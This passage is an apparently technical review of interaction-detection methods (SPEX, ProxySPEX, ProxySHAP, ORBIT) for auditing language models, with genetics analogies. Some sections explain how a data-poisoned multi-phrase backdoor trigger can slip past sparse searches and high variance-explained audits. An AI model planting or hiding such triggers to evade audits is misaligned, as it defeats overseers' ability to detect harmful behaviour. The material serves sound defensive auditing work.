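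SPEX also uses three groupings, and in each one it draws eight random, overlapping blocks of features, which gives 256 sums. Reversing 1,000 features one at a time would require 1,001 versions of every run, so SPEX reverses many features together. A set's coefficient changes sign if the reversed group contains an odd number of the set's features. For 1,000 features, 55 such groups are enough. Their signs can form 36 quadrillion patterns, far more than the 8.3 trillion sets of up to five features. Kang and colleagues take the groups from an error-correcting code, designed to recover messages sent over a noisy channel, so the search can tolerate some misread signs. Including the unreversed version, each run has 56 versions, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs.

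The code also limits the order of the interactions the search can find. In Kang and colleagues' setup, the basic decoder is guaranteed to identify a set only if its features and the misread signs total at most five. Their improved decoder retries the least certain signs, but it still cannot return a set of six or more features. They chose this limit because most of the strong interactions they saw had fewer than five features. Raising it to ten would roughly double the number of runs.

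### Sparsity in a fluorescent protein

Geneticists have checked the sparsity assumption on complete tables, which show what a shorter list would leave out. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) studied two fluorescent proteins, one blue and one red, that differ by 13 mutations. They made all 8,192 combinations in bacteria, sorted the cells by brightness, and used DNA sequencing to count how often each variant passed the sort. They also corrected the brightness values for global nonlinearity.

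They found 260 statistically significant background-averaged terms, of up to seventh order, with third and fourth order the most common. A threshold of P < 0.01 applied separately to 8,192 terms would let through about 80 by chance, so the 260 may include some noise, but the largest terms account for most of the variation.

| Terms kept | Number | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All significant terms | 260 | 0.98 |
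| Largest terms | 81 | 0.96 |
| Largest terms | 48 | 0.94 |
| All single effects and pairs | about 90 | 0.87 |

A short list of terms of mixed orders therefore works better than a longer list of low-order terms. Park and colleagues analysed 20 datasets and found that 6 to 44 terms were usually enough for 90% accuracy. This protein is more complex than most of those datasets, but its interactions are still sparse.

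Poelwijk and colleagues then tested whether they could find the terms from less data. They used a technique called compressed sensing, in which they took a random sample of variants and looked for coefficients that fit the sample while keeping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values small. Between 6% and 11% of the variants (about 490 to 900) were enough to estimate the largest terms and predict the brightness of all 8,192. This method works well with random samples, so the experimenters did not need the structured combinations that the block search uses.

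The protein's interactions are sparse only when effects are averaged. When effects were measured from the blue protein, 31 terms were significant, but they had no predictive value (R² of −0.04). A reasonable fit required every term up to the eleventh order.

Epistatic Net, a method that another group published in 2021, applies the sparsity assumption to a neural network trained on protein data. During training, it adds a penalty on the total absolute size of the Walsh coefficients of the network's predictions. The network can still represent any interaction, but only if doing so reduces its prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. An auditor could train a network like this to imitate the model under audit, but the penalty would particularly discourage interactions that affect few training examples, such as a rare trigger.

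### Do effects shrink as order rises?

A search can save more runs if it can concentrate on low-order interactions. The 16 complete datasets of Weinreich and colleagues mostly support doing so, since larger Walsh coefficients tended to have lower orders. This tendency was statistically significant in 14 datasets before correction for multiple tests. But the datasets cover only three to six mutations each, so they provide no evidence about interactions among seven or more.

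They began with a dataset that seemed to contradict the pattern. It covers six mutations that help *E. coli* resist the antibiotic trimethoprim, and only two of its ten largest terms are single effects. Single effects explain 28% of the variance, pairs 27%, triples 23% and fourth-order terms 14%. The higher orders contribute so much because they contain many more terms. The variance explained per significant term falls from 5.6% for single effects to 2.2% for pairs and 1.3% for triples.

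Two datasets don't follow the pattern even per term. In a hormone receptor with four varied sites, the average three-way interaction explains 10.5% of the variance in cortisol sensitivity, compared with 4.3% for the average single effect. In a study of ampicillin resistance, the one four-way interaction explains 9.1%, slightly more than the average single effect. Weinreich and colleagues also found unusually large individual terms in many of the other datasets, and they suggest that biologists investigate them. (They warn that noise in a Walsh coefficient is roughly 2^L times as large as in a single measurement, for L mutations. By the error formula given earlier, the noise variance is 2^L times smaller.)

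Searching low orders first is therefore a sensible way to explain most of an output, but the average decline does not rule out one large high-order term.

### SPEX on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, rates film reviews as positive or negative. The features are words, and the output is the logit for "positive". In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and the features are words. For both, the output measures how likely the model is to produce the answer it gave to the full prompt.

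They scored each method by its faithfulness, the share of variance it explains on 10,000 new inputs with random masks. The baseline here is the better of two single-feature methods, LIME and Banzhaf values. SHAP, the best-known method, usually scored far lower, but its values are not designed to predict outputs on random masks.

| Task | Features in the input | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Average terms found |
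|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |

SPEX is better in every row, but the perfect score for the shortest reviews means little. For inputs of 8 to 11 words, SPEX had a budget of 16,128 runs, when 2,048 or fewer would cover every subset of the words. For inputs of medium length, much of the gain comes from including pairs. On HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 sentences, an ordinary regression with single effects and pairs scored 0.59, while SPEX scored 0.57.

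The results for long inputs matter most to an auditor, because no other interaction method in the comparison could handle them. SPEX leaves 29% of the variance unexplained for the longest reviews and 45% for the longest DROP paragraphs. For the longest reviews, it found an average of 82 terms with at most five words each, so the terms can cover at most about 410 words. On average, more than 600 words per review appear in no term. Their effects may be negligible or may be part of the unexplained variance.

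The choice of output also limits what an auditor could find on the question-answering tasks. If masking a sentence changes the model's answer, the original answer becomes less likely whether the new one is dangerous or harmless. An auditor would need an output that measures harm directly.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked the model whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which made the right answer less likely.

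The later article *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the failure rate, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced it to nearly zero. This is better evidence than faithfulness on masked text, because the edited prompts are ordinary English. It doesn't quite establish a four-way interaction, since replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked as well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed the same question about as often, but SPEX found different interactions in it, including one among "you", "haven't" and "yet". An auditor therefore can't assume that two models make the same mistake for the same reason.

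### Assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX*, by most of the same team, addresses this by adding an assumption we can call containment: if a set has a large Walsh coefficient, smaller sets within it usually do too.

The method masks random halves of the input, records the outputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees to them. These are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. It then calculates the trees' Walsh coefficients exactly, working up from the leaves. If a tree splits on feature i, and a set S has coefficient L in the branch where i is off and R in the branch where i is on, then

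w(S) = (L + R)/2 and w(S with i added) = (L − R)/2

Finally, the method keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and image captions.

Trees need containment because they grow one split at a time, each on the feature that most reduces the error at that point. If the output contains σ_1 + σ_1σ_2 + σ_1σ_2σ_3, splitting on feature 1 reduces the error immediately. Within each of the resulting branches, splitting on feature 2 reduces it further, and then feature 3 does. With σ_1σ_2σ_3 alone, no first split reduces the error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing a feature.

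To test the assumption, the team took 20 inputs from each of the review and caption tasks and ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variance. For each large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were on it.

This figure overstates the support for containment in high-order interactions. The constant and the single effects count towards the average, though they pass automatically or almost automatically. In the paper's example of the score, the four largest coefficients are the constant, two single effects, and one pair with only one of its members on the list. The pair is the only interaction and is only half supported, but the score is 88%. The list also came from SPEX, which cannot find sets of more than five features.

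Whether containment holds also depends on how we scale the coefficients. In the fluorescent protein, the mutation V45A has an average effect of only −0.08 on brightness but takes part in a three-way interaction of −0.29, which looks like an exception on this scale. *ProxySPEX* uses Walsh coefficients, which we get by dividing the single effect by 2 and the three-way interaction by 8. Their sizes are then 0.040 and 0.036, so the single effect is slightly larger.

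| Task | Inputs tested | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Image captions (MS-COCO) | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The main text and the appendix name different Llama versions. The number of runs was between 2 and 8 times n · log2(n), or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* explained roughly 15% to 25% more of the variance than the LASSO, a regression on single features that sets many coefficients to zero, and the gap widened as the number of runs grew. On reviews and captions it matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

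The team also tested the trees on functions that violate the assumption. They built these functions from ten random sets of five features each, with no smaller sets, and the trees performed poorly. SPEX is slower but does not need the smaller sets, so an auditor who suspects this kind of interaction should use it.

### Tests and successors from 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from the teams that built the methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) assesses SPEX and notes that it was tested on only a handful of datasets. It also questions one of the more impressive results, in which SPEX often picked out the HotpotQA sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The human labels don't indicate how the sentences combine, so they can show that SPEX found relevant text, but not that it found the right interactions.

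In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, a different group, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), tested *ProxySPEX* much more widely, comparing it with other methods on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs. For inputs with up to 25 features, they could calculate the true interactions from the complete table of outputs. Comparing estimates with these true values is a stricter test than predicting masked outputs. ProxySPEX was the best earlier method when runs were scarce, but the group's own method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors with both few runs and many.

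ProxySHAP also fits trees, but then corrects the interactions computed from them, which may differ from the network's. Thies and colleagues estimate the correction from the differences between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions on the same runs. This works well for single features and often for pairs. For interactions of order k among n features, however, their bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1).

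With n = 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs (k = 2), 10,000 for triples and 100 million for sets of five. In experiments, the correction sometimes made higher-order estimates worse, even with large budgets. An auditor who uses a tree method on a long prompt will usually have to report uncorrected high-order interactions, which describe the fitted trees rather than the network.

Thies and colleagues point out that many of the models behind their tabular datasets were boosted trees, which may favour tree-based methods. Their method kept its advantage on other kinds of models. But for larger tables, they could calculate the true answers only because the model they tested was made of trees, so there is still no exact test of high-order interactions in a language model with hundreds of features.

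*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applies SPEX to a model that generates proteins, with a budget of 100,000 and a maximum order of five. Relatively few coefficients were enough for a good fit, and most of the variance was at low orders. The study drew 64 samples for each evaluation and compared an output based on their average with one based on their maximum. The average was usually easier to fit, so an auditor who cares about the worst of many sampled answers should expect a similar loss of accuracy.

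### What a faithful sparse model can leave out

Suppose ten features together add 5 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and the rest of the prompt gives the log-odds a variance of 1 across half-masked inputs. A sparse model that omits the ten-feature interaction but reproduces everything else perfectly would still explain 97.6% of the variance. Sparse searches on real models often leave 30% or more unexplained, so nobody would notice the missing 2.4%.

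A larger test set would not help much. The *ProxySPEX* experiments used 1,000 random test masks per input, and there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 half-masked inputs contains all ten features. With Kang and colleagues' 10,000 masks, about ten inputs would contain all ten features, but those ten large errors would barely change the average.

This trigger satisfies containment, since every subset of the ten features has a Walsh coefficient of the same size. But it violates sparsity, because the effect of 5 is divided among 1,024 coefficients of about 0.005 each. A search that kept 200 of them would predict an increase of about 1 on the full prompt instead of 5. A search limited to sets of up to five features could find at most 638 of the coefficients, so it would predict an increase of at most about 3.1.

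It probably would not find even those. Estimating a coefficient of 0.005 to within a quarter of its size takes about 690,000 random runs, because all the other effects act as noise. Yet about 3,070 half-masked runs will usually include at least one with all ten features present. The harmful output may therefore already be in the data used to fit the sparse model, even though the list of interactions does not show it.

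Kang and colleagues report that searching for a few large Möbius coefficients, as they did in earlier work, failed in practice because the Möbius form amplifies noise. That search would otherwise seem better for this conjunction, which has only one large Möbius coefficient. Converting the results of a Walsh search to Möbius form afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the formula for a ten-feature Möbius coefficient multiplies any error by 1,024.

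Parity, by contrast, is as sparse as possible, with one large coefficient, but it breaks containment completely. SPEX can find a parity of up to five features, as the search for {4, 6, 9} did, while a tree method has no basis for choosing its first split. An auditor can cover both cases by running a structured search and examining the individual outputs that the sparse model predicts worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating how interactions are distributed by computing them for only a small set of salient features. As a search for triggers, this would have the same weakness as the genetic shortcuts that screened single SNPs first.

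### Why trained networks favour low orders

Theory gives a reason to expect the interactions in a trained network to be mostly of low order and to contain one another. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the average error. On random inputs, the parity of ten features is hard both to learn this way and to search for, because no smaller group of features carries any information about the answer. A small change towards the right set therefore barely reduces the error.

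A staircase is much easier to learn. In σ_1 + σ_1σ_2 + σ_1σ_2σ_3, the network can learn the single effect first, which makes the pair easier to detect, and learning the pair then makes the triple easier to detect. *ProxySPEX* cites work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues on this property, including a result that a version of it is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn functions of a few features by gradient descent. It also cites theoretical work by Hahn and Rofin and by Abbe's group showing that transformers, the type of network behind language models, are biased toward low-order functions. Consistent with this, Ren, Xu and colleagues found in experiments on trained networks that early training strengthened low-order interactions and that higher-order ones appeared later.

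This tendency makes both assumptions more plausible for behaviour that a network learns from ordinary data, but it doesn't guarantee them. It also does little to stop a network from learning a conjunction, because a conjunction has effects at every order that the network can build on.

The order of an interaction also depends on which inputs we average over, and training data are very different from half-masked prompts. Suppose an attacker adds ten particular phrases and a harmful answer to 1% of the training examples, and each phrase also appears independently in 1% of the others. About half of the examples that contain any one phrase are then harmful, compared with 1% overall. Each phrase therefore has a strong effect by itself on the training data, so a preference for low orders would help the network learn the association. With only these examples, the network might respond to two or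 three of the phrases. If the attacker also includes examples with nine of the phrases and a harmless answer, training favors responding only to all ten. An auditor who masks half the prompt will then see the ten phrases together in about one run out of 1,024.

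## Checking a reported interaction, and a report that there are none

Any large search can return interactions that do not exist. Scientists usually rule these out by repeating the measurement on new data, but one team retracted a prominent genetic study that had passed this test.

### Thirty interactions that replicated

In February 2014, Gibran Hemani, Joseph Powell and colleagues reported in *Nature* that pairs of common genetic variants interact to change how active certain genes are in human blood. They had data on 7,339 genes in 846 people. Thirty of the interactions replicated in two other datasets (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025, *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*).

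Hemani's team had measured only about 530,000 variants per person, not the whole genome. Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, looked for the same interactions in whole-genome sequences from 450 people. They replicated many of them, but a single third variant in the sequencing data could fully explain each one. Hemani's team replied that a third variant could not explain interactions between a variant near the gene and one far from it.

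They kept working on the problem. Powell told Retraction Watch (*Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics*, 2021) that they submitted a short warning about their statistical test to *Nature* in October 2015. Several rounds of review and hundreds of billions of simulated tests followed. In their *Retraction Note* of August 2021, Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues concluded that the test can produce too many false positives when a measured variant imperfectly tracks an unmeasured one with a large effect. Thirteen of the 14 authors agreed to retract the paper. The other, Greg Gibson, accepted the new interpretation but argued that a retraction would discourage scientists from correcting their own work.

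### How an omitted feature imitates an interaction

Ignatieva and Ferreira illustrate the problem with eight genomes. The table groups the genomes by the two measured variants and adds a trait that depends only on a third, hidden variant.

| First variant | Second variant | Genomes | Hidden variant | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 2 | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | 2 | absent | 0 |
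| absent | present | 2 | absent | 0 |
| present | present | 2 | present | 1 |

A researcher who can't see the hidden variant will calculate an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although neither measured variant does anything.

The match need not be perfect. Suppose the hidden variant adds b to the trait, and let q(1,1) be the share of people with both measured variants who also carry it, with q(1,0), q(0,1) and q(0,0) defined in the same way. Then

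apparent interaction = b · [q(1,1) − q(1,0) − q(0,1) + q(0,0)]

If half of the people with both variants and 10% of everyone else carry the hidden one, the apparent interaction is 0.4b. If the second measured variant is independent of the other two, then q(1,1) = q(1,0) and q(0,1) = q(0,0), so the apparent interaction is zero.

de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, prove a similar result and measure the problem in simulations with real human genomes. They simulated traits with no interactions and tested for them at the 5% level. With 250,000 people and two weakly correlated variants (R² of about 0.1), up to 28% of the tests reported an interaction. Some researchers had treated pairs with an R² below 0.1 as safe to test, which these results contradict. More data made the problem worse, because a larger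 sample shrinks the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

Replication does not rule out a false interaction caused by a hidden variant, because the variant accompanies the same pair in any new sample from the same population. Ignatieva and Ferreira simulated such false interactions in 10,000 people, and the significant ones replicated in another 10,000.

Replication catches interactions that arise by chance. Murk and DeWan found only one significant interaction across their ten diseases, for a fungal skin infection, with a P value of 4 × 10^(−13). In the replication data, the interaction was not significant and its effect was in the opposite direction. This failure to replicate is less surprising given the number of tests. With 45 billion pairs per disease and a threshold of 10^(−12), we would expect about 0.045 false hits per disease, or 0.45 across all ten.

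The distant pairs in the retracted study remain harder to explain. De los Campos and colleagues found no excess of false positives when the two variants were on different chromosomes. But they tested a single interaction term at the 5% level, whereas Hemani's team used a more complicated test with a far stricter threshold. An auditor should therefore check the significance test and threshold the audit will use on data known to contain no interactions.

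### When an audit can make the same mistake

An auditor who switches features on and off independently and at random is well protected against this error, because the rest of the prompt can't vary with the features. It can in logs of real conversations, so an auditor who relies on them doesn't have this protection.

Suppose a customer-service model reveals account details in 30% of the logged conversations that contain both "urgent" and "refund", and in almost none that contain only one of these words. Both words appear in one company's template, which also includes an instruction to skip identity checks. That instruction causes the leaks, and the two words have no effect. The interaction still replicates in next month's logs, because they contain the same template.

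Wood and colleagues had to find the third variant to expose the error. An auditor can insert the two words into prompts without the template and check whether they have any effect. This test works even if the auditor never learns about the instruction.

An auditor who has only logs can still calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to produce the apparent interaction. The bracket in the formula above cannot exceed 2, so the hidden feature's effect must be at least half the size of the interaction. Ignatieva and Ferreira make a more precise calculation for genes, using reconstructed family trees of DNA. They estimate that an unmeasured variant with an effect of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could have produced 12 of the retracted interactions.

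Random masking also fails if switching the features on or off changes something else. Two long sentences might each fit within a model's input limit but together push out the safety instruction at the start of the prompt. The behaviour then changes only when both are present, and any new set of masks will give the same result. To test whether length is responsible, the auditor can replace both sentences with irrelevant ones of the same length.

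### Mutations that should change nothing

*Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape* analyses fitness measurements for nearly all 262,144 combinations of the four DNA bases at nine sites in an *E. coli* gene. It reports that the interaction between two mutations often changes with the genetic background, even when the backgrounds differ only in which stop codon they contain. A stop codon is a three-letter signal that ends a protein. Swapping one for another leaves the protein equally short, so it should not affect how other mutations interact.

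A reviewer for the journal *eLife* called this "very strange" and worried that it came from noise in low-fitness variants, which make up 93% of the data. A second reviewer criticised the rule for classifying interactions by a fixed cutoff of 0.05. Under this rule, an interaction of 0.06 in one background and 0.04 in another would count as a change. If each fitness value had an error of 0.02, the difference between two such interactions would have an error of 0.057, larger than the cutoff.

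The revised version, *Fluidity and Predictability of Epistasis on an Intragenic Fitness Landscape*, uses all six repeats of the experiment instead of one and replaces the cutoff with a rule based on measurement error. Part of the background dependence among low-fitness variants turned out to be noise. The number of fitness peaks (variants fitter than all their neighbours) fell from 514 in the original study of these data to 127. The main pattern among high-fitness variants remained.

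The first reviewer was then "more convinced" that synonymous mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein, alter interactions. According to the revised analysis, most of this effect comes from synonymous mutations that themselves affect fitness. So a control assumed to be inert can have a real effect.

An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by including a feature whose two states are exactly the same text. Any interaction that involves it must be noise or a bug. Including irrelevant sentences also shows how much the network reacts to edits in general. If 5% of randomly chosen sets of irrelevant sentences have interactions above 0.4, an interaction of 0.45 in a suspicious set is not very impressive.

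### Testing a claimed interaction directly

The largest estimate in a search is usually too high, because picking the largest favors estimates inflated by error as well as real effects. Among 1,000 features there are 166 million sets of three. If none of these sets had a real interaction and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate would still be nearly six standard errors from zero.

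The auditor should therefore measure the claimed set again with runs that were not used to find it. A set of three takes eight runs per background, so 50 new backgrounds take 400 runs. This tests only one hypothesis, so an interaction two standard errors from zero is much stronger evidence here than one six standard errors from zero was in the search. Some of the backgrounds should come from other prompts. If the interaction appears only in masked versions of the original prompt, the auditor should limit the claim to that prompt.

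The masked value, which is the text that replaces a missing feature, can cause an interaction. If every run uses the same masked value, that interaction will appear in all of them, even when the masks are new. The auditor can repeat the test with, say, ten different neutral masked values and report how often the interaction keeps its sign.

A fitted model should also predict the output for feature combinations that the auditor held out of the fit, but randomly chosen combinations are a poor test of a high-order term. If two models differ only in whether they include an effect that requires eight features together, they make the same prediction for 255 of every 256 half-masked inputs. The auditor should hold out inputs with all eight features and inputs with only seven of them, and compare the two models on those.

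These checks can expose a false interaction but can't show how many real ones the search missed. To estimate that, the auditor has to plant interactions and see how many the search finds. The easiest way is to add a fixed amount to the recorded score of every run that contains a chosen set of features, then repeat the search. This needs no new model runs, but it tests only the search. Fine-tuning the network to respond to a chosen set tests the whole procedure, including the masks, the replacements and the score.

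The person running the search should not know which sets were planted, and the planted sets should vary in order and strength. Planting more sets gives a tighter bound on the detection rate. If the search finds all of 20 planted sets, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Finding all of 60 raises that lower bound to 95%.

### ORBIT: planted interactions and a real protein

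In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (August 2026) used a method called *ORBIT* to study where in a neural network information about interactions of each order becomes available. They first tested it on planted interactions. They built artificial tables of outputs for four on-off features, each table with all its variation at a single order, from first to fourth. They also built a parity table and a series of mixtures of first-order and fourth-order effects. Their analysis recovered the planted orders exactly.

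That is a useful check of the code, but the tables were complete and noise-free. The Walsh transform always recovers the coefficients used to build such a table, so the test can't measure how often the method would find an interaction in real data.

They then turned to GB1, a part of protein G, with four positions varied. They trained small networks on 424 variants with at most two mutations and tested them on 8,309 variants with three or four. To measure interactions, they formed groups of 16 variants that covered every combination of the original amino acid and one alternative at each position. They calculated Walsh coefficients for the measured fitness, the networks' predictions and the numbers inside the networks, then trained linear probes (simple regressions) to predict the measured coefficients from the internal ones. They tested the probes on groups whose alternative amino acids the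 probes had not seen.

The comparison included a standard network and three networks that first convert each amino acid into a list of numbers, called a token. In two of the three, each token depends on only one position. In the third, called Residual Interaction Tokenization (RIT), each token also includes information about how its position pairs with the others. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues trained each network from 20 random seeds. The table gives average R² values on the test groups.

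| Network | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Fourth-order probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Independent tokens | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Nonlinear independent tokens | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| RIT | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.23 |

The clearest difference was at the token stage, where RIT raised the R² of the pairwise probe by 0.25, from −0.05 to 0.19 (95% interval for the gain, 0.18 to 0.31). Independent tokens contain no pairwise information by construction, so their probe could only predict a constant. The gain shows that RIT's pairwise information is related to the protein's real interactions, which its design did not guarantee. But RIT was not significantly better than the other token networks at predicting fitness, at recovering third-order or fourth-order interactions, or in the last-layer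 probes for those orders.

A negative R² means that a probe's predictions were worse than guessing the average of the test values, but the probe can still have learned something. With independent tokens, the fourth-order probe at the token stage had no information, so it could only guess the average of its training data. It scored −0.18 because that average differed from the test average. The last-layer probes in the table did about as badly, or worse. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues added one or two layers to the standard network, the fourth-order probe improved to −0.05 and −0.04. Those scores are better than guessing the training average but still don't justify reading fourth-order interactions out of the network.

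The weak fourth-order results don't show that the protein lacks fourth-order interactions. No network's training data included variants with more than two mutations. The measured coefficients also contain noise. In Walsh form, this noise is equally large at every order, so it obscures the true coefficients most where they are smallest.

### What the sequel adds

In October, *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, to test whether information about high-order interactions fades towards the model's last layers. For each of 31 stages in the model and each of the 15 sets of positions, the researchers trained three small networks to estimate how closely the model's internal numbers tracked the measured interaction. They divided the estimate at the last stage by the highest estimate at any stage.

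The first run suggested that high-order information faded. On average, the ratio was 0.107 lower for third and fourth order than for first and second. Removing all the groups that contained one particular amino acid widened the gap to 0.184, which seemed to confirm the result.

They then trained all 1,395 small networks again with the same code, data and random seeds, and the gap shrank to 0.017. Two other reasonable ways of scoring the retrained networks gave a gap of 0.011 and a gap of 0.015 in the opposite direction. They now say the question is open. They didn't find out why the two runs differed, though the hardware may have contributed. In one case they checked, two types of graphics processor gave different scores, each matching one of the runs. An auditor who trains any part of the measuring method should therefore repeat the training several times and report the spread of the results.

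Two of the researchers' control tests are also worth copying. In one, they scrambled the pairing between internal numbers and measured interactions. An early version, which used one small network for several sets of positions, still showed a relationship after the scrambling because the network had learned to recognise which set each example came from. Training a separate network for each set fixed this.

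The other problem was a validation test meant to detect false differences between orders. It had only four orders to shuffle, so its smallest possible P value was 1/3 and it could never have detected a difference at the 5% level. They replaced it with a test that could. Before relying on a check, an auditor should run it on a case that ought to fail.

### Why a good average fit does not limit the worst error

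Auditors who find no dangerous interactions often support the result with a high share of variance explained. Suppose a network's log-odds of a harmful answer average −7 across inputs, with a standard deviation of 1. A conjunction that occurs in one input in a million adds 10. (A set of 20 features is fully present in about one half-masked input in a million.)

A model that reproduces everything except the trigger leaves a variance of about 10² × 10^(−6) = 0.0001 unexplained, so it explains 99.99% of the variance. On a typical input that contains the trigger, it predicts a 0.1% chance of harm when the true chance is 95%.

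The auditor probably wouldn't notice even the missing 0.01%, because a test set of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of containing no example of the trigger, in which case the fit looks perfect. The auditor would need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

More generally, if a model leaves a share u of the variance unexplained, its error on a fraction p of the inputs can be as large as √(u/p) standard deviations of the output.

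| Variance explained | Possible error on 1 input in 1,000 | Possible error on 1 input in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 | 548 |
| 95% | 7 | 224 |
| 99% | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 10 |

Counting large individual errors, as Park and colleagues did for proteins, helps only if one of the tested inputs contains the trigger.

How much a one-in-a-million input matters depends on who sends the inputs. If a service receives ten million requests a day that resemble the test inputs, the trigger appears about ten times a day, but someone who knows the trigger can use it in every request.

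### What a negative report has to state

*Hypothesis-Based Analysis of Gene-Gene Interactions and Risk of Myocardial Infarction* is a good example of a negative report from genetics. It describes a search for pairwise interactions in 2,967 people who had early heart attacks and 3,075 who had not, with a second sample for checking. The search covered only variants chosen under two stated hypotheses and found nothing significant. The conclusion is limited to "strong interaction effects as a common risk factor", within the scope of those hypotheses. The abstract describes the study's power to detect plausible effects as "reasonable", but an auditor should report power as a number.

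Suppose an auditor studies a prompt of 40 sentences. In each of 20,000 runs, every sentence has a 50% chance of being replaced by a neutral sentence of the same length. The score is the log-odds of a harmful answer, with a standard deviation of 2 across runs. The auditor estimates the background-averaged interaction for every set of sentences up to some order, using a significance threshold that corrects for the number of sets tested. The last column below shows how large an interaction must be to have an 80% chance of being detected.

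| Order | Number of sets | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 658,008 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 848 million | 14 | 107 |

The search is sensitive to interactions between pairs of features, but it is useless for sets of ten, where an interaction would have to change the log-odds by 107 to be detected. No realistic interaction is that large. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that mentioned only the 20,000 runs.

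The keep rate also affects what the auditor can detect. If each feature is present half the time, detecting a pairwise interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an equally large single effect. At a keep rate of 90%, it takes 11 times as many.

The individual outputs give separate evidence about high-order interactions, so the auditor should report the highest score as well as the list of interactions. Every set of up to nine sentences almost certainly appears in full in at least one of the 20,000 runs, as do all but about three of the 848 million sets of ten. If no run has a high score, the auditor can rule out most conjunctions of up to ten sentences that would produce a high score whatever else is in the prompt. The auditor could still miss a trigger that another sentence suppresses, or one that raises the score only slightly.

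The report also has to name the output scale and describe the backgrounds, because either choice can create or hide an interaction.

The detection rate on planted interactions shows how much a negative result should lower the estimated chance that a real one exists. Suppose that before the audit the prompt had a 10% chance of containing a dangerous interaction of a certain kind. If the search detects 95% of such interactions and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it detects half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it detects none, the chance stays at 10%.

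### Two ways to report the same search

Suppose the auditor plants 60 interactions of each order in the table, each adding 3 to the log-odds. The search finds all of those among two, three or four sentences, 54 of the 60 among five, and none of those among ten, which is roughly what the table predicts. It finds no other interactions. The auditor could then write:

> We tested 20,000 versions of this 40-sentence prompt, each made by randomly keeping each sentence or swapping it for a neutral one. We found no interaction among two to five sentences that changed the log-odds of the harmful answer by 3 or more on average. With the same search, we found 234 of 240 planted interactions of that size, including 54 of 60 among five sentences, but none of 60 among ten.

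The sentence is long, but it gives what the auditor varied, how large an effect the search could find, and where the search stopped working. The words "on average" are necessary because the search could miss an interaction that changes sign between backgrounds.

An overclaiming version might read:

> We tested 20,000 combinations, explained 97% of the model's behaviour and found no dangerous interactions, so hidden combinations of inputs will not cause harmful answers.

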